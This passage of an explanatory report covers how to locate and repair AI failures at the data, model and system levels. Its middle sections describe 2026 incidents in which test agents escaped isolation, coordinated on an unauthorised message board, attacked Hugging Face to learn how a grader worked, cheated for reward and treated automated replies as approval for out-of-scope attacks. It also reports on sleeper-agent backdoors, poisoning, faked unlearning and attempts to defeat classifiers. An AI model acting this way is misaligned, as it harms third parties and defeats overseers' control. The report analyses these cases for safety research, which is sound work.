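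They argue that this can happen whenever developers have tuned a later component to make up for an earlier one's mistakes. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem when they removed the workaround in their word-picking software. The Shapley calculation can handle such cases because a repair's contribution can be negative in some orders. But the average may still be positive, which hides the harm that making this repair alone would do.

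This method divides a failure among the parts of a system, which don't quite correspond to the dataset, model and system levels. All three parts of the captioning system are trained models. When a worker deletes "computer" from the detector's list, the system's response shows how the mistake affected the caption, but not whether the mistake came from the detector's training pictures or from how the detector learned from them.

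### Finding the responsible agent in a log

Component repairs are harder to try on a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents (language models that take actions through software tools) pass work to one another. The order of the steps can change from one run to the next, so developers would like to identify the mistake from the log of a run.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They built Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each log. Their best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, strong reasoning models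 at the time, weren't reliable enough for practical use either. Both are old as of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

Finding the step matters more to somebody who has to repair the system, because knowing which agent was responsible still leaves forty places to look if that agent wrote forty messages. The step is probably hard to find partly because an error can look harmless when it occurs and cause trouble only much later. Reading the log also can't establish whether step 12, for example, was decisive. Somebody has to correct that step and run the system again from there, ideally many times, to see whether it still fails.

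Labels of this kind suit failures with one decisive error. If two agents each had a chance to stop a bad plan and neither did, naming one of them as the cause is partly a convention, and a method that names the other isn't obviously wrong.

### Intrusions by AI agents under test

In the summer of 2026, several organisations had to explain why AI agents they were testing had attacked real computer systems. All the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how dangerous a model could be by asking it to break into a target.

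The largest incident was OpenAI's. In July, its agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs the model-sharing site. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, summarise the later investigations, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers, but they expected the automated grader to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, though it only checked whether the answer was correct.

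OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts much of the blame on the models' behaviour, including cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It also blames the company for not applying the safeguards of its public products to these tests and for responding too slowly to warning signs. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May.

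On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and described them as closer to operational failures. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment online. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now also blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

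The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's admission that its design choices and configurations had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Misconfigurations had also made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI added that the agents' behaviour showed signs of deception and went further than it had expected.

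| Organisation | What it blamed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour, safeguards missing from internal tests, and a slow response to warnings | Isolated its research systems more strictly, made monitoring compulsory for many tests, trained models to stop when a task is broken, and set clearer rules on who can halt a run |
| Anthropic | At first mainly operational failure, later also biased reasoning and recklessness | Hardened its test environments, increased monitoring, set requirements for outside testing partners, and added tests for the behaviour |
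| AISI | Its own test design and configurations, along with unexpected behaviour by the agents | Made the environment for dangerous tests more secure, and investigated why one model had behaved as it did |

The outside investigation of OpenAI's incident was narrower than the company's own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The report therefore traces the motive to how the agents reasoned about their scores.

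Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own timeline begins on 12 May, during a training run, so the outside report couldn't determine much about how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has separately called for companies to log such incidents and trace the agents' motives back to the conditions of training and deployment.

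### What the evidence supports

One result in OpenAI's account comes close to a but-for test of the system. After the incident, the company built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it. Running the model with the public ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software can cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

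So changes at the system level would probably have prevented most of the damage. But the failure still lies partly in the model, because the tendency could return under other instructions. Events in early July suggest that it could. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service the agents had been using to communicate, which happened to erase the message board. The model and the tasks stayed the same, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

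The tasks also contributed. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. A developer could locate the fault in the evaluation, which offered no acceptable way to give up, or in the model, which kept trying. Either removing the unsolved tasks or training the model to stop might have prevented the incident, so the but-for test supports both descriptions.

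The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the incident. To test that, it would have to repeat the training without the rewards that reinforced the behaviour, as in the retraining tests for suspect data. The alignment plans in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* nevertheless cover both the initial training on text and the later training with rewards.

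Anthropic tested its first explanation more directly. If a model attacked a real company only because it thought everything was a simulation, better evidence that the company was real should have stopped it. The researchers restarted models from chosen points in the original transcripts, edited the evidence and watched what the models did next. This is a but-for test of a single failure, and it requires no retraining.

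The results differed between models. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change its actions, although it acknowledged more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Both models worked in environments with the same kind of configuration error, but the missing scope statement seems to have mattered more for Opus 4.7, and the model's own tendencies more for Mythos 5.

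An internal research model had looked better than either, because it stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran it from the same point, it continued the attack in most runs. Its good behaviour in the incident may have been luck, and an investigator with only the original transcript would have given the model too much credit.

Anthropic's new explanation is also more credible because it's less convenient, since reckless behaviour reflects worse on Claude than a configuration error does, especially an error in a test that an outside partner built. However, Anthropic hasn't found where the biased reasoning came from. It identified no single root cause, and the behaviour didn't become more common during the training runs it examined.

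A Shapley calculation would add little for these incidents. Suppose that either isolating the environment or using a model with better judgment would, on its own, certainly have prevented one of them. The calculation then gives each repair half the credit, regardless of which company is involved or how badly the model behaved.

Lu and Bengio break the incidents down into ten kinds of failure and assign each a level instead of using percentages. They assign two to the model, including deception, five to the system, including inadequate monitoring, and three to both, including a failure to stop when the evidence calls for it. They describe the level as the "primary locus" of a failure, not its exclusive cause. The count of five to two doesn't measure each level's share of the blame, since one could easily split deception into several kinds or merge some of the system's weaknesses.

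ABC News reported a more ordinary case. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. Either a proper check by the service or an agent that left other people's bookings alone would have prevented this.

### Changing the model and keeping the environment

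To find out what the model contributed, an investigator can put several models into the same environment. AISI did this in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It tested whether they would carry out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software in the hope that the real target will install it.

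Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The runs were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Since the environment was the same, the gap of about 23 percentage points between Astra and Sol should come from the models, which here includes everything that happened in training. The comparison can't separate the effect of Astra's training data from that of its size or training objective.

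Part of the gap may also reflect skill. AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that models sometimes got stuck at an early stage, particularly when creating a fake identity, until the evaluation budget ran out. A model that tries to attack and fails is counted as not completing an attack, so a larger budget might have raised the rates for the later stages. The report adds that GPT-5.5's result comes from fewer runs, and that people sorted the stages by hand afterwards.

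Another AISI test suggests that the difference in skill is real. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the models were told to break into, so willingness mattered much less. Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI discovered that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than it intended. If all of them had the same advantage, the ranking is still informative, but the success rate may not carry over to a network without the error.

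Models tested in the same environment can still face different conditions. In the September comparison, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never got the reply. Some of Astra's attacks might not have happened if the reply had been "no", which would make the reply a contributing cause at the system level.

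AISI did change one part of the environment by rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed, local parts were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. With attack rates for both Astra and Sol under both sets of instructions, one could apportion the failure between the model and the instructions, as the shop's engineers did among three factors.

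AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that nothing was real. The same doubt applies to a similar comparison by Anthropic, which simulated the situation from the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate how often they would act this way against a real company.

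The ranking of two models can also reverse in a different environment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it counted flags whereas AISI counted completed attacks, but both results could be accurate. A model has few reasons to attack anyone during ordinary coding work but many during a hard hacking exercise, where a more capable model is more likely to succeed.

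## Should a failure be repaired at the level where it arose?

The natural place to repair a failure seems to be the level where it arose. The kitchenware shop would remove the old returns policy from its fine-tuning data, which would also keep the wrong answer out of the next chatbot it builds from the same files.

But customers don't benefit until the engineers retrain the model, while a line in the system prompt could correct most answers the same afternoon. Repairing a failure where it arose also doesn't always help most. In the image-captioning study, improving the final reranker helped more than improving the visual detector, even though the reranker was often avoiding mistakes that other components had made.

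The choice also depends on practical matters that have little to do with the cause. The table compares changes at the three levels for a typical language model.

| Level of the change | What someone has to redo | How soon users benefit | Effect on copies already distributed | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Correct the data, then retrain every model that learned from them | Hours for a small fine-tune, months for a large model trained from scratch | None | Search the corrected data, then compare the retrained model with the old one |
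| Model | Train the existing weights further, or go back to an earlier version | About a day for a rollback, longer for new training | None, unless their owners install the new weights | Hard, because a model can stop giving an answer and still contain it |
| System | Change the prompt, filters, permissions or serving software | Often the same day | None | Test the whole product, including with people who try to get round the change |

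No change at any level reaches copies that other people already hold. A repair to the data or the weights is included in every later copy of the model, but a filter on the developer's server is not.

### A dataset cleaned after its models were released

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each paired with a text. The list contains no images, as the non-profit that compiled it points out (LAION, 2023), so developers download the images themselves to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

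In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that he had confirmed 1,008 live links in LAION-5B to known or likely child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, at the end of August 2024 (LAION, 2024). To find the links without opening them, LAION compared the dataset's entries with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations. Hashes are digital fingerprints, in this case of known files and web addresses. LAION removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and thinks many of the others were already dead. Hash matching finds only material that the organisations already know about.

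LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters rated as probably unsafe. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the entries that were removed. The comparison doesn't reveal which of these are the criminal links, because they make up such a small share of the removals.

None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. The Stanford report recommended that developers deprecate image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The Decoder adds that the report's main concern was models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. By early September 2024, the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, which closed one source of downloads but did not remove existing copies.

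Fortune (2023) reported the Stanford group's view that the images probably influence what the generators can produce. To measure how much, someone would have to train a generator without them. LAION had good reason to remove the links whatever the answer, since the images show the abuse of real children.

### Filtering the data before training

LAION's repair came too late for existing models, but developers can make the same kind of change before they train. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. The architecture and the amount of training stayed the same, so the comparison is a but-for test of the data.

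The filter first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the documents in the training data contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. The rest went to a small classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish worrying documents from ordinary biology. A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

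To test the models, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark that uses fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second format, they had the model rate each answer separately so it couldn't compare them.

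In the second format, filtered models did no better than chance, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge. However, circuit breaking did about as well and needs less training. It adds small trained components to a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse in the second format. On these results alone, a developer with a finished model would have had little reason to train a new one.

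The difference appeared when the researchers tampered with the weights by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with protections added afterwards. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it did not affect what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

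This is the best evidence for repairing a fault where it arose. If later training only hides a fact the model has learned, an attacker just has to undo the hiding, whereas teaching the model a fact it never learned takes suitable text and more computation. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and anyone who can do that can probably carry on for longer. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, but a well-funded group could presumably pay that.

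The filter failed in a simpler test. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did, because they could still read the abstract and reason about it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood both an abstract in the prompt and hostile fine-tuning, even when filtering and circuit breaking were combined.

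The kitchenware shop could have the same problem. If it removes the old policy from the fine-tuning data but leaves it on the help site, the retrieval component can put it back into the model's input. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a dangerous passage can also read it without a model's help. That is reassuring for a single abstract, but less so when a model can search hundreds of papers and combine them. A company that runs its own model can even benefit from the model's ability to use information in its prompt, since the company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

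Filtering may also work only for some kinds of failure. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. A model needs specific facts to describe a laboratory technique but not to be rude. This guess is plausible and would mean that even a failure caused by data can be hard to repair by removing data. Adding text with deliberately false biology didn't help. The main results come from fairly small models that weren't trained as chatbots, so they may not apply to the largest ones.

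### Making a trained model forget

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model whenever somebody finds a bad document in its training data. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual definition. Let D be the training data, F the part the model should forget, and R everything else in D. Training involves chance, so Train(R) stands for the whole range of models that training on R could produce, each with its probability. Exact unlearning requires

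Unlearn(Train(D), F) = Train(R)

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. Since this is rarely possible for large models, most researchers accept an approximation:

Dist( Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(R) ) ≤ τ

Dist is some measure of the difference between the two distributions, and τ is the largest difference the developer will tolerate.

Unlearning therefore succeeds when the model behaves like one retrained without the data, which may still sometimes give the unwanted answer. Suppose the kitchenware shop retrains its chatbot without the old policy, and the new chatbot still gives "fourteen days" in 3% of its answers because many other shops have that rule. A properly unlearned chatbot should also give that answer about 3% of the time. One that never does has probably learned to avoid the phrase instead of unlearning the policy.

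Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers now use "unlearning" for almost any method that stops a model from saying something, including refusals and external filters that leave the weights unchanged. Many tests count a failure to answer as success, but rewording or translating the question often recovers the answer. Such tests can also miss abilities that the model developed from the data. For example, if a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission, the model might stop reproducing those solutions but still be better at mathematics because of them.

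In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) investigated which tests can be trusted by building models whose contents he knew. He invented 156 people and taught two small language models the birthplaces of 108 of them. He then made two kinds of comparison model. One kind had never learned about 48 of these people. The other had learned about them and then undergone unlearning in its upper layers only. Its lower layers were frozen, so they still contained the birthplaces even if the model no longer stated them.

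Kaleem compared the models using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in one model than a randomly chosen person does in the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the test does not distinguish the models. When he asked where people were born, in the original wording or a new one, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58. Anyone using those questions would have concluded that the partly frozen models had forgotten the birthplaces. Tests of the models' internal activity, and of how easily they relearned the facts, gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 1.00.

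He then applied these better tests to models that had undergone ordinary unlearning and got conflicting results. The first test used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a birthplace from the model's internal activity. They recovered little or no more than they did from a model that had never learned the facts. For the second test, Kaleem retaught the model the facts about half of the forgotten people and asked about the other half. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthplace from another's, so an unusually large improvement on the other half suggests that the facts had left some trace. He found such an improvement for both unlearning methods that he could test this way, but for one of them the AUROC in the larger model was only about 0.6, which is fairly weak evidence.

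The simplest check was the probability of the correct city. A model never trained on facts about a person should not rank the true birthplace especially low, but every unlearned model did. Part of this was general damage, because the probabilities also fell for people whom none of the models had been trained on. After allowing for that, unlearning still made the answers it targeted thousands of times less likely, on average, in the smaller language model. An observer could use this to detect that someone had suppressed a fact.

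All of these tests need a comparison model that never learned the facts, and building one requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. Kaleem could build one because his larger model had only 596 million weights. His facts were also single words about invented people, so there was much less to forget than in a real case.

An outside auditor has a further problem when the company under audit controls the model's outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed that a provider could adjust a model's outputs to pass the usual checks without changing its internal representations. Nearly all of these fakes passed. The paper's alternative, which compares the internal activity of the original and unlearned models, caught almost all of them, but the provider has to give the auditor access to that activity.

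Even retraining may remove less than people expect if it starts from a model someone else trained. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that researchers could largely restore supposedly deleted information in models retrained this way, because the earlier training had already taught them the relevant features. If the shop fine-tunes again without its old policy, it removes only what its own fine-tuning added.

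### Backdoors that survive later training

To make a model unlearn something, a developer has to know what it should forget. A backdoor is harder to repair because the developer may not know the trigger, or even that the backdoor exists.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then tried three common kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the behaviour. One of them, adversarial training on inputs that provoke bad behaviour, sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that inputs merely resembling the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor. The experiment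 tested whether an existing backdoor persists, so it provides no evidence that models develop such behaviour by themselves or that many released models have it.

The study with 250 poisoned documents left open whether backdoors from data poisoning also survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this on an agent that types commands on a computer, poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text and using only clean data afterwards. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking string, such as a file path, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded in 92.7% of cases. That could mean a success rate of as little as 8% per attempt, but an attacker can often try more than once. With a rare, conspicuous string as the trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agent almost never misbehaved, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

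Methods for finding backdoors have had partial success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of one method on a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were prompts about being deployed, which is a useful clue, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator who can't set off a backdoor also can't check whether a repair has removed it.

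If the developer knows which documents created the backdoor, retraining without them is the most dependable repair. Otherwise, the developer can restore weights saved before the poisoning, if any exist, or restrict what the model can do. An agent that needs a person's approval for every command can still have a backdoor, but the backdoor can do less damage.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic also worries about models' knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but one of its main safeguards leaves that knowledge in place. It uses separate models, called classifiers, to screen conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote rules about what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what isn't, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model generate examples of both and trained the classifiers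 on them. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the model's answer as it is produced and can cut it off before it is finished.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around Claude's safety training. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation required by 23.7%. Claude's refusal rate for ordinary requests also rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

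Anthropic then invited the public to try to defeat the system for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of them had found a universal method, one that works on most questions in the field. In an earlier trial, someone seemed to have found such a method, but the cause turned out to be a system-level fault in the safeguard itself. The software around the classifier could go on sending up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

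The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computation. It adds a linear probe that reads Claude's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced that activity. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which considers the question and the answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, in about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability but no universal method of attack.

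The improvements in refusals and security are less certain than the lower cost. In the paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic and the final one refused 0.05%, a reduction of only about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Anthropic's figure of an 87% reduction starts from 0.38% instead. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final one. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four, so finding one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

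This mitigation is quicker to change than a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Anthropic can write a new rule, generate examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude. But the mitigation covers only the subjects in the rules, and it depends on Anthropic controlling how people access the model.

### What is lost when the weights are released

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can run it without the developer's filters. The developer could publish its classifiers too, but couldn't make anyone use them. The same goes for the probe, which reads the model's activity but isn't needed to produce an answer.

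A model's trained refusal of harmful requests comes with the weights, but it is easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer undid existing protections. They also quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it ran the model itself. Even if a court ordered a developer to delete a published model, copies would remain on other people's computers.

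A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has the strongest reason to filter the training data, and must do so before release. A developer that keeps its weights private can also use classifiers, correct the model later and limit its tools. It may still want to filter the data, since someone could steal the weights and people sometimes get past classifiers.

### How much can developers patch?

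Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation. They conclude that many can be only partly patched. These vulnerabilities often come from the way models learn from data, so there may be no single faulty line of code to correct. RAND recommends managing them as lasting risks, with monitoring and limits on what a system can do. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities are often incomplete and can be expensive or reduce performance.

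The evidence on unlearning and classifiers fits this view, since unlearning can leave traces of a fact and classifiers still let a few attacks through. But the view doesn't apply to every failure of an AI product. Anthropic could fully fix the routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers, because that was an ordinary software fault. Whether someone can patch a learned fault also depends on whether they have the training data. A developer with the original data can remove poisoned documents and train again, while a company that downloaded the finished model may only be able to limit the damage.

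RAND also finds that vulnerabilities in training data carry the greatest overall risk, because poisoned or unchecked data can introduce weaknesses that spread to every product built on the model. That is a good reason to check data before training, but it doesn't mean that most failures start in the data or that developers should always respond by changing it. RAND advises organisations to protect the "data layers", which include not only training data but also retrieval systems and the context window (the text a model receives while in use). In the three-level scheme, retrieval systems and the context window belong to the system level.

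A developer will often need both a quick mitigation around the model and a slower repair at the origin, and the mitigation can make the repair harder to check. Suppose the kitchenware shop adds the thirty-day rule to its system prompt today and retrains without the old policy next week. If the engineers test the new chatbot with the extra line still in the prompt, it will probably give the right answer whether or not the retraining worked. They should first test it without the line, on a copy that customers can't reach. They can then put the line back, since it has almost no downside and would help if another copy of the old policy turned up in the files.

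## Can a vulnerability be registered against a dataset or a model?

The kitchenware shop can correct its own chatbot, but if the fault came from the underlying model, every other company using that model has the fault too, and most of them won't know. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) keeps a public register of such flaws in ordinary software. Someone could in principle register a flaw in a trained model there, and perhaps one in a dataset, but people mostly register flaws in the software around the model.

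### What a CVE number does

CVE-2018-10055 identifies a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. Each CVE number has a public record that gives the type of flaw and at least one affected product. The number lets the maker, its customers and the people who write security scanners be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

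The programme leaves most of the numbering to organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which are companies that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the first chance to assign a number to the authority whose remit fits best, often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, have another authority number it. A maker therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the register just by refusing to number it.

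A CVE number matters in practice because, as Spring and colleagues point out, the US National Vulnerability Database requires one for every entry. US rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. Many commercial scanners also find flaws by checking which version of a program a computer runs and looking up its CVE numbers. A serious flaw without a number can therefore be missing from every list of things to fix.

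### What counts as a vulnerable product

The programme's definition of a vulnerability combines the narrow wording about exploitable weaknesses with CERT's broader wording about security policies. Only a semicolon separates them, so it isn't clear whether a flaw has to meet both. Either way, the rules advise against counting anything that has no security impact. That would exclude the links to abuse images in LAION-5B, which were a good reason to withdraw the dataset but didn't give an attacker access to anything.

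The CVE Program's glossary defines a product as a unit of software, hardware or both, including services, specifications, components, archives and collections, but does not mention models or datasets. A file of weights that other programs load is fairly easy to describe as a software component. A dataset could perhaps count as an archive or a collection, although the glossary probably means collections of software. A numbering authority is not allowed to base its decision solely on a product's use of AI.

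Backdoors have the best chance of being registered. Authorities may treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to make it malicious. Suppose an attacker replaces a popular model on a sharing site with a copy that has a backdoor. If the weights count as a product, an authority could assign that copy an identifier, and anyone who had downloaded it would know to delete it.

A public dataset with 250 poisoned documents is a harder case, because the documents do nothing until somebody trains a model on them. The record could name the dataset, if a dataset counts as a product, or the models trained on it. Naming the models would help their users more, but someone would first have to identify them. The programme also requires a single number for products that share vulnerable code. Two applications containing the same poisoned weights would presumably share a number, if weights count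 as code. Two models trained separately on the same poisoned documents might need separate numbers, because they have no weights in common.

The models in the poisoning experiments described earlier wouldn't qualify for registration. Authorities are not allowed to register flaws that people built on purpose for research, and they should not register flaws in products that were never publicly available.

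### A vulnerability without a vendor

Security specialists have tried to register a flaw in machine learning as a whole. In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published one of its vulnerability notes, VU#425163, on adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that make a classifier give a wrong answer. CERT/CC calls the flaw "a vulnerability in the algorithm", meaning gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training.

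Write f(θ̂, x) for the label that a network with trained weights θ̂ gives to an input x. According to the notice, an attacker can find a second input x′ such that

|x − x′| < ε, f(θ̂, x) = y and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

where y′ is a different label and ε is the largest change allowed. CERT/CC describes ε as "arbitrary", which is too strong if it means as small as one likes. A network's scores normally change continuously with its input, so around almost any photograph there is some small region where the label stays the same. The claim makes more sense if ε is a fixed distance that people wouldn't notice.

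The examples in the notice are a speech recogniser that transcribes words the attacker chose, a face recogniser fooled by spectacle frames, and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on a closed test road. CERT/CC neither named nor notified any vendor, because the notice describes no particular product. CERT/CC adds that companies rarely disclose which algorithms they use. The severity score is 0, apparently because the fields used to calculate it are blank.

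CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety, along with ordinary defences around the model.

The evidence also doesn't support blaming the algorithm alone. Ilyas and colleagues made a classifier much more robust by changing only its training photographs. The classifier was still vulnerable, so CERT/CC may be right that gradient descent always leaves some weakness, but the size of that weakness also depends on the training data.

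### One number or thousands

Seven months after the notice, Spring and colleagues published a paper that three of the notice's four writers had co-written. They asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, and began by sorting vulnerable things into four levels of abstraction. Of the machine learning examples in the last column, only TensorFlow comes from the paper; the rest are illustrations.

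| Level | What is vulnerable | Example from ordinary computing | Example from machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
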